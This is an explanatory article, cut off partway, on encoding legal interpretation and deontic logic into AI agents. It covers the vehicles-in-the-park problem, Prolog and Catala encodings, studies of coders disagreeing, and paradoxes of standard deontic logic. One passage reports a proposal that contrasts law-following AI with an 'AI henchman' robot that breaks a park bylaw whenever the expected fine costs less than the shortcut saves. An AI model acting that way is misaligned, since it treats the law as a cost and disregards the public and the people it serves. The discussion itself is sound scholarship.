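# Building Canons of Construction and Deontic Logic into AI Agents

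## What are canons of construction and deontic logic, and why build them into AI agents?

Canons of construction are maxims that judges use to interpret legal texts. Under one well-known canon, a general word after a list covers only things like those on the list. Deontic logic is a family of formal languages for obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians developed it to check which duties follow from which rules. Researchers are now trying to build both into AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. These agents buy things, send messages, move money and sometimes steer machines. Researchers hope the agents will stay within the law, and that people and other agents will be able to predict what they will treat as lawful.

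A short invented bylaw shows what an agent would have to cope with:

> (1) No one may bring a car, motorcycle or other vehicle into the park.
> (2) Anyone who does must remove it at once and pay 50 dollars.
> (3) An emergency vehicle may enter when answering a call.

This example adapts one that lawyers know as "no vehicles in the park", from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958). A delivery robot, a knee-high box on six wheels with an electric motor, arrives at the park gate carrying somebody's lunch. May it go in?

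### Reading the bylaw with canons

Canons are presumptions about what a statute means, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025). Semantic canons are based on how people ordinarily use language, while substantive canons favour or disfavour certain outcomes.

The canon about lists is called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". Under it, "other vehicle" in clause 1 covers only things of the same kind as cars and motorcycles, but the canon doesn't define that kind. The robot is banned if the kind is motorised things that move on land, and allowed if it is machines that people ride.

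In 1926 William McBoyle had a stolen airplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and prosecutors charged him under a law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. The law listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". His lawyers argued from *ejusdem generis* that the law did not cover airplanes. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1930), the Tenth Circuit applied the same canon and upheld the conviction. It reasoned that an airplane is the same general kind of thing as a car because it propels itself and carries passengers and freight. It added that Congress had already named every known self-propelled land vehicle, so the general phrase had to cover something more.

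In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Justice Holmes relied mostly on ordinary meaning, the canon that words carry their everyday sense unless something shows otherwise. In everyday speech, he wrote, "vehicle" calls up a picture of a thing moving on land. He also used the list, but drew the opposite conclusion from the lower court, that nobody who enumerated land vehicles so carefully could have meant airplanes. Since both sides could invoke the same canon in reading the list, that canon did not decide between them.

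Ordinary meaning does little to settle whether the robot is a vehicle. It passes Holmes's test because it moves on land, but many people would sooner call it a gadget or a machine.

Judges also read each word in light of the whole text. Clause 3 makes sense only if "vehicle" already covers ambulances, so the word is not limited to private cars driven for pleasure. Clause 2 slightly favors excluding the robot, because it presupposes a person who brought the vehicle in and can remove it at once. The robot came alone, and its operator may be in another city.

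The rule of lenity is a substantive canon under which judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It would help the robot's operator, but judges turn to it only after the other tools have failed, and they disagree about how much doubt is enough. It is also unclear whether a 50-dollar payment under a park bylaw is a criminal penalty.

None of these canons is an invariable rule, and some conflict with each other. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples of how courts read words that modify a list. In a law on automatic telephone diallers, the Supreme Court applied the modifier at the end to everything before it. In a sentencing law, it applied the phrase "involving a minor" only to the last of three listed offences. A different canon supports each reading, and which one applies depends on context (punctuation, structure, how alike the items are). Programming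 the canons as a flat checklist will therefore produce contradictions.

### Words and purposes

These choices reflect a larger disagreement between textualism and purposivism. Textualists think judges should read a legal text by the ordinary meaning of its words, while purposivists think they should read it by the purpose lawmakers meant it to serve. Both camps accept that the legislature makes the law and the judge interprets it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) explains, but they disagree about how a judge best respects that division of roles.

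A purposivist would ask why the council banned vehicles. If it wanted to protect small children from fast, heavy machines, a slow robot may be harmless. But if it wanted to keep business traffic off the paths, the robot is the kind of vehicle it meant to ban. The bylaw doesn't state a purpose, so somebody has to supply one before the method can give an answer.

In the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*, an appeal court followed a statute's purpose over a narrower reading of its words. Lawrence Burr had pulled a chicken coop on iron wheels down a road. The law required "vehicles" to have pneumatic tyres, because iron wheels damage road surfaces. The local magistrates found that the coop was not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of that Act and told them to convict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* treats the case as a clash between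 the principle that courts should pursue a statute's purpose and the principle that they should punish only what the statute unequivocally forbids. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" meant, but they disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word in this Act. The answer might well have been different under a tax on vehicles.

After *Garner v Burr*, a central definition of "vehicle" would need a separate entry for each statute. An engineer could not simply write one definition for every agent to look up whenever a law contains the word.

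### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

A legal text is ambiguous, in the broad sense that matters for agents, when it supports two or more defensible answers, as in the case of the robot. Linguists use the term more narrowly, for an expression with separate senses. For example, "call" in clause 3 could mean an emergency dispatch or any telephone call.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "At once" in clause 2 is vague, since two minutes is surely fine and two days surely isn't, but no sharp line divides them. Lawmakers often choose vague words deliberately. A speed limit can be a number, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, careless driving takes too many forms for any measurable test. In an Oxford thesis, Endicott (1997) goes further, arguing that nobody can remove vagueness from law altogether and that it leaves some legal requirements, though not all,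 indeterminate.

Open texture is the unavoidable uncertainty about whether a general word applies in borderline cases. A word can seem clear until someone invents a thing that its users never considered. Hart later took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, but he had already described the idea in 1958. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A car is clearly a "vehicle", but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes are in the penumbra. Deduction can't settle those cases, because the facts don't come already classified. "Someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word applies.

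If a computer is given the premise that the robot is a vehicle, it can prove that the robot must leave and that 50 dollars is due, but it cannot prove that premise from the bylaw. This seriously limits any formal encoding of law.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller went further in his reply to Hart. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller offered a counterexample to show that a rule's language could never settle any outcome by itself. He imagined that people wanted to mount a truck used in the Second World War, still in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. If Fuller is right, even easy cases depend on some understanding of the rule's purpose, and an agent that matches words to objects will sometimes fail even when the text seems clear.

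### Duties and rulings

The bylaw also has the same structure however "vehicle" is read. Clause 1 is a prohibition, clause 2 imposes obligations and clause 3 grants a permission; deontic logic writes these as O not, O and P. The duties in clause 2 arise only after somebody has broken clause 1. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and simple systems handle them badly. When an ambulance arrives, clause 3 conflicts with clause 1 and has to prevail. The bylaw doesn't state this ranking, but human readers supply it without noticing.

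If the robot's operator and the park keeper still disagree, a court can settle the matter with an authoritative judgement, which binds the parties because of who made it and how, whether or not everyone finds it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical end to Burr's case, in which a magistrate writes "fine: five shillings" on the court record and the bailiff then collects five shillings. A bailiff who treated that figure as only one consideration and worked out a better one would have taken over the magistrate's job. A court's decision may bind the parties even if it misreads the statute, and it may bind later courts if they treat it as precedent. A well-reasoned interpretation does not have this authority on its own, though it is harder to explain why anyone should have such authority over an encoded rule.

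### Why agents raise the matter

People deal with unclear bylaws informally, by asking the keeper or by taking a chance and arguing later. An agent may have to act in seconds with no one to ask, and if a company installs one reading of the bylaw, its whole fleet gets that reading.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) has framed much of the recent discussion. It considers future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It argues that designers should make these agents comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, in high-stakes settings, especially government. A law-following AI is loyal to the person or body it works for, but only within the law. It refuses to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to achieve legal ends.

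They contrast it with what they call an AI henchman, which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when doing so is useful, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In the park example, if the keeper catches one trip in a hundred, the 50-dollar payment costs a delivery company an average of 50 cents a trip. A henchman robot would take the shortcut whenever it saved more than that, while a law-following robot that classed itself as a vehicle would go around the park.

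To make this work, *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties without necessarily having rights. It compares an agent to a knife that could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade, and suggests that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. The paper does not call for perfect obedience to every law and would let agents take some legal risks. It leaves open how far the requirement should reach into private life. Whether automatic compliance is desirable is a separate dispute.

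O'Keefe and his co-authors are also sceptical of building such agents by having engineers translate a few fixed rules into code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined. They reply that language models can already read laws in plain English, "with some reliability". Some of their evidence is dated. On a benchmark called LegalBench, GPT-4, now several generations old, applied legal rules correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, while models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. The general argument has held up better than the figures. The best reason to translate the bylaw into logic anyway is that reading a rule well most of the time is different from applying it identically every time and being able to prove it.

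Even an AI agent that reads well needs a way to decide what to do when the law is unclear, which *Law-Following AI* lists among its open questions. The agent could follow its own best legal judgement, but it might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties its conduct to a human authority. The prediction would have to exclude any chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence, since neither makes an act lawful. Some rules also almost never reach a court, probably including those that govern lunch deliveries in parks.

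Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, place the proposal in a wider field. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the right values and instructions, and legal alignment draws on law to do it. Their survey divides the work into three pathways:

- Using the content of law as a target. An agent that markets a product would refrain from fraud as a human seller must, whether or not the statute formally applies to it.
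- Adapting methods of legal interpretation, canons included, to guide how AI systems reason when rules run out or conflict. This covers statutes, and also the rules that AI companies write for their own models, such as an instruction to "uphold fairness".
- Borrowing legal structures as blueprints for trust and cooperation. Agency law, for instance, sometimes obliges an agent to go back to its principal and ask for clarification.

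The survey supports law-following AI mainly on grounds of legitimacy. Legislatures and courts make law in public and answer for it, whereas companies mostly write the rules for their models themselves. The survey presents legal compliance as a "lower bound" on good behaviour and does not claim that it is enough. O'Keefe is one of the survey's contributors, so its support for law-following AI is not independent confirmation.

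The survey also lists the interpretive method, textualist or purposivist, among the choices a designer has to make. In the park example, that choice could determine whether the robot enters the park.

### What an engineer could encode

"Encoding the law" can mean several things, which are often confused. An engineer might encode the *content* of the bylaw: which things count as vehicles, what is owed, and who is exempt. The engineer could also encode the *logic of its duties*, so that the software can work out that a breach triggers removal and payment, and that an ambulance on a call commits no breach. A third option is to encode the *method for reading the bylaw*: the canons, the order in which to try them, and what to do when they conflict.

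A robot can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others. A robot with flawless deontic logic but a bad definition of "vehicle" will conclude that it may enter the park, and so break the bylaw. One with a sensible definition but poor logic may correctly stay out of the park, yet fail to work out that it has to leave if it strays in by accident. One with excellent canons may produce two good readings of the bylaw and have no way to choose between them.

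The last robot is the most faithful to the bylaw, which supports two readings. If its maker builds in one reading, the robot becomes predictable, but a software company has then settled a question the council left open, perhaps on purpose, so that a keeper or a court could deal with new machines as they appeared. If the maker keeps both readings, the robot still has to go in or stay out. It can stop and ask, which works if someone with the authority to answer is there in time. Otherwise, waiting at the gate has the same effect as the strict reading, which no one with authority has chosen.

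## How is a statute written as rules that a computer can run?

Programmers usually encode a statute as a set of if-then rules. Prolog has been a common language for this since the 1980s. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules, and running it checks whether a given statement follows from them. The park bylaw is short enough to encode in full.

### The park bylaw as a program

The encoder starts by splitting each clause into a conclusion and its conditions. In clause 1, the conclusion is that somebody has broken the ban, and the conditions are that they brought a thing into the park and that the thing is a vehicle. Each of these becomes a predicate, which is a named statement with blanks. For example, `vehicle(X)` means "X is a vehicle". Clause 3 is an exception, so the encoder adds it to the rule for clause 1 as another condition, that the thing is not exempt. Below, P stands for a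 person or company, X for a thing and T for a time.

```
breach(P, X, T)      if brings_in(P, X, T) and vehicle(X)
                        and not exempt(X, T).
exempt(X, T)         if emergency_vehicle(X) and answering_call(X, T).
must_remove(P, X, T) if breach(P, X, T).
must_pay(P, 50, T)   if breach(P, X, T).
```

vehicle(X) if car(X).
vehicle(X) if motorcycle(X).
vehicle(X) if emergency_vehicle(X).
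vehicle(X) if other_vehicle(X).
```

To run it, someone adds the facts of a case and types a query. Here the fact is that a delivery company brought a robot in at noon, and the query is whether the company owes 50 dollars:

```
brings_in(lunchco, robot7, noon).
must_pay(lunchco, 50, noon)?
```

Prolog works backwards from the query. The company must pay if there was a breach, and there was a breach if it brought in a vehicle that was not exempt. The program already contains the fact that the company brought the robot in. For `vehicle(robot7)`, Prolog tries the last four rules in turn, finds no fact that satisfies any of them, and returns "no". If someone adds the line `other_vehicle(robot7)`, the same query returns "yes".

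The bylaw doesn't supply that line. The rules reduce "vehicle" to other predicates until they reach `other_vehicle`, where a person has to fill in the answer. Leaving it blank amounts to choosing the lenient reading, because Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so the robot is allowed in. The programmer could instead make the software stop and ask the user, who would then be interpreting the bylaw.

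Those few lines contain several other choices. The query treats a company as "bringing" a robot into the park even if the robot drives in alone. The exemption depends only on the moment of entry, so an ambulance that arrives on a call can stay all afternoon. `must_pay` is only a label, and nothing in the program marks it as a duty that somebody might break. Deontic logic can express such duties.

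### The British Nationality Act

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. In the summer of 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri spent two months translating it into rules that a computer can run, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that she translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules. Most of what she left out amended other acts, dealt with offences or gave discretion to a government minister.

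Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. The first draft expressed this as one rule with a few conditions. But section 1(3) depends on which subsection made somebody a citizen, so the rule's conclusion had to include a section number and a date. Under section 50(9), a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, and under section 47, a child can become legitimate if the parents marry later. "Parent of" therefore had to become "parent of, on a certain date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error with existing legislation.

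Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions through negation as failure, the same device that kept the robot out of the definition of "vehicle". Section 11(1) grants citizenship to one group, and section 11(2) excludes some of its members. The program gives the exception its own predicate, and the main rule applies only if the program cannot prove that the exception holds. This relies on a closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. The assumption is reasonable when the act lists every case, but much less so when another statute might matter, and they admit that lawyers find it notoriously hard to be sure they have found every relevant provision.

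Treating a failure to prove something as proof that it is false gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. That conclusion then counts as showing the contrary, and the baby is refused citizenship, which is the opposite of what the act intends. The team fixed this by requiring proof that the baby has an identified father and an identified mother, and that neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the proof fails and the baby is a citizen. Writing out every way in which a known parent might fail to qualify would have taken too many rules, so the program asks the user instead.

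The user has to supply many of the facts. The program prompts for dates and places of birth, whether someone has renounced citizenship, and whether someone had a right of abode under an earlier immigration act. The statute also contains phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program treats these conditions as met and gives a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

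Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity in the act than they had expected, but they had picked it partly because it was fairly self-contained and, in 1983, had no case law. Its vague phrases are also at the lowest level of detail, below concrete questions about birth and parentage. They ran only a limited number of test cases, and they say that they were applying rules mechanically and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. The project is good evidence that a computer can run a long, mostly definitional statute, but a statute that depends on the meaning of a word like "vehicle" is harder.

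### General rules and exceptions in Catala

In the Prolog version of the bylaw, the general rule has to mention its exception. If the council later exempts wheelchairs, someone must add a second `exempt` rule or, in a less tidy encoding, rewrite the ban itself. Statutes instead state a general rule, then modify it paragraphs later without changing the original words.

Catala is a programming language that copies this habit. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, set each paragraph of law directly above the code that encodes it, and let a later paragraph override an earlier one with the keyword `exception`. Underneath is a version of default logic, in which a conclusion holds as long as nothing blocks it. The basic unit looks like this:

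`⟨ exceptions | condition :- result ⟩`

The computer evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one produces a value, that value is the answer. If two or more do, the program stops with a conflict error. If none does, the computer checks the condition and returns the general result when the condition is true, and an empty value when it is false.

Their running example is section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home may leave up to 250,000 dollars of the gain out of their taxable income, but certain married couples may leave out 500,000. The cap becomes:

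`⟨ ⟨ | qualifying joint return :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩`

For a single seller, the inner unit is empty, so the cap is 250,000. For a qualifying couple, the inner unit gives 500,000, and the general figure is not used. If the programmer forgets the `exception` keyword, both figures apply to the couple and the program halts with a conflict error. A simple Prolog program with the same two unranked rules would return both amounts. Merigoux and colleagues treat a conflict error as a sign of either a programmer's mistake or "a fatal flaw in the law".

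Catala also makes the programmer spell out details that the statute leaves implicit. Section 121 requires two years of ownership and two years of use. The code turns two years into 730 days, relying on a regulation, and keeps separate lists of ownership periods and use periods because the two need not overlap. Progress was slow, and four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15 per cent of the section.

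In the larger test, the team encoded the rules for French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. The encoding came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its results matched those of the official online simulator in the cases that the team could compare. The team also read the simulator's source code, which is part of an open project called OpenFisca, and found a mistake. The law exempts one-child families in overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca had left out this exemption, and its maintainers corrected the error.

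French income tax partly motivated Catala, though the 2021 paper does not encode it. Merigoux had reverse-engineered the state's tax software, which was designed in 1990 and had 80,000 lines in a custom language that only a handful of experts could read. In 2021 Catala was an open-source research tool with a working compiler, which translates Catala code into an ordinary programming language.

Merigoux and colleagues also produced a machine-checked proof that the central step of the compiler is correct. This guarantees that the compiled program does what the Catala code specifies, but a person still has to check that the code matches the law. They tested this kind of check with 18 law students who had no programming experience, using code with a planted bug that reversed a comparison ("at least" instead of "at most"). Seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but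 only two of those seven spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour crash course, but the other five certified code that was wrong, which is a warning about relying on lawyers' sign-off.

### What different formalisms make easy or hard

*Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice* (Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues, 2018) encoded the same three problems in three systems other than Prolog and Catala. Answer set programming, a relative of Prolog, searches for complete and consistent sets of conclusions. Structured argumentation builds arguments for and against a claim and works out which ones survive counterarguments. Defeasible logic uses rules whose conclusions hold unless a competing rule blocks or overrides them. All three let the person writing the rules rank one above another.

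One of the problems was a licence to evaluate a product. The licensee must not publish the results without approval and, if it does, must take them down within 24 hours. Only the defeasible logic tool, SPINdle, had built-in symbols for obligation and permission. In the other two, the encoders had to invent names such as `obl_publish` and `obl_not_publish`, then add a line stating that the two conflict. Without that line, the software would treat them as unrelated. The paper concludes that defeasible logic made encoding easier and less error-prone, and that the other encodings would take more work to update when the law changes. One co-author, Guido Governatori, helped to build SPINdle and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the published code supports it.

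In the smallest problem, two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict on whether a defendant is responsible. The law presumes innocence unless someone proves responsibility, and an innocent defendant gets compensation. The answer set program returned nothing because the evidence was contradictory. The argumentation tool returned only the evidence. SPINdle derived that the defendant was not guilty and was owed compensation, because doubt about responsibility does not block later conclusions by default. With a different setting, it also derived nothing. Whether the defendant gets compensation therefore depends on the choice of software, or on one setting within it.

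(The published code also swaps the two pieces of evidence. In the description, A clears the defendant, while in all three encodings A implicates him. It makes no difference here because the two are equally reliable, but this is a six-rule example written by specialists.)

Batsakis and colleagues also encoded American requirements for reporting the side effects of new drugs, which took 96 rules. Every system answered in a fraction of a second. The obstacle was writing the rules, which people had to do entirely by hand, with no tool to help them.

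Rules written for one of these systems will not run in another. LegalRuleML, an XML format from the standards body OASIS, is designed to let projects exchange them. A LegalRuleML file uses tags to mark each rule's conditions and conclusion, whether it states an obligation or a permission, which rules it overrides, and which passage of the statute it came from. It can also store alternative readings of the same passage. The format doesn't do any reasoning, so a separate program has to translate the file into the language of a particular tool. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, think a standard like this could be of great benefit, but that it may be more feasible for national bodies to choose or endorse one.

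### When several people encode the same law

People who share a format can still write different rules. Witt and colleagues tested this with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding projects. In the first week, each separately encoded four sections of the Australian Copyright Act, on exceptions such as research, parody and news reporting. In the second week, they held a two-hour meeting to agree on a list of terms, then encoded three other sections. They used a language based on defeasible deontic logic, which combines defeasible rules with symbols for duties and permissions.

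The researchers then measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, first in the files as submitted and again after standardising names and tenses and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average overlap between coders | Week 1, as submitted | Week 2, as submitted | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.27% | 57.64% | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.01% | 16.85% | 38.72% |

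These figures compare strings of text and do not directly measure legal outcomes. Two encodings can share no rules and still give the same answer in every case. For example, one section covers literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions, while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a ranking between them. Both are valid. The rise in shared terms in week 2 is unsurprising, because the coders had just agreed on a list of terms. The sections were also different, so the meeting may not explain all of the rise. The meeting clearly failed to make the rules alike.

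Some of the differences matter legally. Under the act, certain factors "shall" count in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders encoded this as an obligation to consider the factors, and one left the obligation out. Another provision covers "research or study", which one coder treated as a single term and another split up. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so treating them as one term risks departing from the law.

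In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a short extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked for a web tool to tell users whether the extract applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and similar family payments, and student loans. Student loans have an exception for "undue hardship".

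Courts agree that each kind of debt on the list stands alone, so a tool should check each one separately, but only two of the 15 tools did. Several teams thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling as a student. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Adding a law student barely helped. One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, as did one of the nine other teams. The law students mostly understood the provision, but their outlines and flowcharts did not say what should happen to a user with two kinds of debt, so their partners guessed.

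"Undue hardship" is open to interpretation, and American courts use two tests for it. None of the teams without a lawyer noticed the ambiguity. Six turned the phrase into a question for the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six mixed teams saw the problem. One told users to see a lawyer, and the other five made the test stricter so that it would fit into code. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty.

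Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said they would let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the six law students agreed. The participants were students and recent graduates who worked for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded firms with years of experience. Still, the extract was only a few lines long, and the errors were in the part that was supposed to be easy.

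### Why encoding is already interpretation

In each of these projects, the encoder had to decide something that the text left open, such as what counts as a parent, how long a year is, or whether "shall" creates a duty. Some of these choices have a clear legal answer that a careful encoder can look up. Others don't, but the program runs either way, so an encoded choice is harder to notice than one in a lawyer's memo, where a reader can see the argument. Burdon (2024) distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting the same instrument, so the result may also depend on the encoder's profession.

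Mistakes of this kind spread quickly once a government uses the software. Australia's "robodebt" system, which Witt and colleagues cite as a warning, contained legal errors and raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The class action settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

The paper's remedy is for encoders to follow the steps that an Australian court would. They read the words, then the context and the purpose, and turn to the canons of construction if the meaning is still unclear. They then write the rules and test them against material such as decided cases. Where a term stays vague, they mark it with an asterisk and a note that a human must interpret it. Even so, the paper describes the result as only one subjective interpretation, because the Australian constitution gives the courts final authority over what a statute means. This does not settle whether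 an official encoding could have legal force of its own.

Supporters of encoding reasonably reply that the ambiguity was already in the statute and that writing out the rules exposes it. Sergot and colleagues found a gap this way. Suppose an abandoned baby becomes a citizen because nobody knows the parents, and the parents later turn up and do not qualify. The logic requires withdrawing the conclusion that the baby is a citizen, but the act makes no provision for this, and its drafters seem not to have thought of it. When the team demonstrated the program in January 1984, Home Office officials who had worked on the act said such a tool could help with drafting.

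The reply is strongest before a law passes, when the people who find a fault can still fix it. After that, an encoder who discovers a gap has no power to fill it. The reply also works better for missing cases and conflicting rules, which show up as soon as someone runs the right test, than for vague words, which cause no error message and which the drafters may have wanted. If the park's council had encoded its bylaw before passing it, it would have had to discuss delivery robots when it reached the blank at `other_vehicle`. It might have banned them by name or let the park keeper decide. An engineer who finds the same blank years later, with a fleet of robots to deploy, can only guess which the council would have preferred.

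## How does deontic logic represent duties, permissions and breaches?

In the Prolog version of the park bylaw, nothing linked `must_pay` to the act of paying, so the program could not distinguish a company that had paid from one that still owed the money. Deontic logic makes that link by treating "it is obligatory that" as an operator with its own rules of inference.

### Standard deontic logic

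The best-known system, standard deontic logic, is a revised version of one that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If p is a statement such as "the car leaves the park", then Op means that p is obligatory. Prohibition and permission are defined using O and ¬, which means "not". If ¬p is obligatory (O¬p), then p is forbidden. If ¬p is not obligatory (¬O¬p, shortened to Pp), then p is permitted.

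The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists three principles that the system adds to ordinary logic. The arrow → means "if ... then".

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, so is its second half.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **N:** if logic alone proves p, then Op. This makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds odd, but logicians mostly keep it for convenience.

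Logicians usually explain these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory happens there. Op is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. The system assumes there is always at least one ideal world, so D holds because p and ¬p can't both be true in the same world. Our own world need not be ideal, so Op does not imply p, and people can break rules.

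### Duties that follow from other duties

K and N together have a consequence called closure. Suppose that q follows logically from p. Then N gives O(p → q), and K turns that into Op → Oq. Anything that follows from a duty is therefore also a duty. This is harmless when a duty to leave and pay yields a duty to leave, but in 1941 Alf Ross found a worse case. Let m mean that someone mails a letter and b that they burn it, and read ∨ as "or":

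```
1. O m                      the duty
2. m → (m ∨ b)              true by logic
3. O(m → (m ∨ b))           from 2, by N
4. O m → O(m ∨ b)           from 3, by K
5. O(m ∨ b)                 from 1 and 4
```

A person who burns the letter has fulfilled the duty in line 5. Likewise, in the park example, a duty to remove a car would produce a duty to remove it or set fire to it. Some logicians defend closure by saying that line 5 is true but pointless to mention, and that the person who burns the letter has still broken line 1. This is a fair defence of the logic as a description of duties, but it is less help to an engineer whose software lists duties and ticks them off.

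Permissions have a similar problem. "You may park at the north gate or the south gate" normally offers a choice. In standard deontic logic, P(n ∨ s) is true if the driver parks at either gate in at least one ideal world, so parking at the south gate may still be forbidden. A "free choice" principle, under which P(n ∨ s) implies both Pn and Ps, would restore the choice, but it would also make any permission imply permission to do anything. If the driver may park at the north gate, then by closure P(n ∨ s) is true whatever s stands for, and the new principle yields Ps, even if s stands for burning down the park.

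Robaldo and Liga, in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, object to closure because it adds duties that have no penalty of their own. If John must pay £100 in cash, closure adds a duty to pay £100. They accept that this is true as a description, but they think of duties as a list of tasks, each with a penalty for failure, and the second task has none. In software, closure could multiply penalties, as the park bylaw shows. A ban on cars entails bans on red cars, on cars on Tuesdays, and on red cars on Tuesdays. Someone who drives a red car into the park on a Tuesday has broken four bans, and a program that charges 50 dollars per broken ban would fine the driver 200 dollars.

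Robaldo and Liga assume that a duty without any penalty is ineffective. This seems too strong, since laws often impose duties on ministers without saying what happens if they fail, but the counting problem doesn't depend on that assumption. To address the problem, they derive only duties equivalent to the original and charge once for each equivalent set.

In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins agree with the philosopher John Broome that someone who camps on a Thursday breaks a general ban on camping "at any time". No separate Thursday ban is needed, so dropping closure would not give the camper a defence. They then add a second rule to the example, which permits camping on Tuesdays. Strict closure would derive a Tuesday ban from the general one, and that ban would conflict with the permission. They would keep closure only as a presumption that a more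 specific rule can defeat.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Clause 2 of the bylaw causes more serious trouble because it is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot represent such duties properly. Let e mean that a car enters the park and f that its driver pays 50 dollars. Line 3 below is not in the bylaw. It states the ordinary background rule that people who stay out should not have to pay.

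```
1. O ¬e                     clause 1
2. e → O f                  clause 2
3. O(¬e → ¬f)               no payment without a breach
4. e                        the car enters
5. O ¬e → O ¬f              from 3, by K
6. O ¬f                     from 1 and 5
7. O f                      from 2 and 4
8. ¬O ¬f                    from 7, by D
```

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, although lines 1 to 4 describe an ordinary afternoon in the park.

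Writing the rules differently doesn't help. If clause 2 becomes O(e → f), it adds nothing to clause 1. "If the car enters, the driver pays" is automatically true in any world where the car stays out, so O(e → f) follows from O¬e by closure. The same reasoning derives "if the car enters, the driver gets a medal", or any other consequence of entering. If line 3 becomes ¬e → O¬f instead, the contradiction disappears, but the new line follows from the fact that the car entered, so it no longer works as a separate rule.

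That version also leaves both O¬e and Of in force. The logic combines them into a single duty to stay out and pay for having entered, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls the pragmatic oddity. The underlying problem is that nobody breaks a rule in an ideal world, so ideal worlds don't show what a driver should do after breaking one.

### Conditional duties and ranked worlds

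Dyadic deontic logics use a two-place operator, O(f | e), which means that f is obligatory given e. In the usual version, it is true if the driver pays (f) in the best of the worlds where the car enters (e), even though none of those worlds is ideal. Clauses 1 and 2 can then both hold without contradiction.

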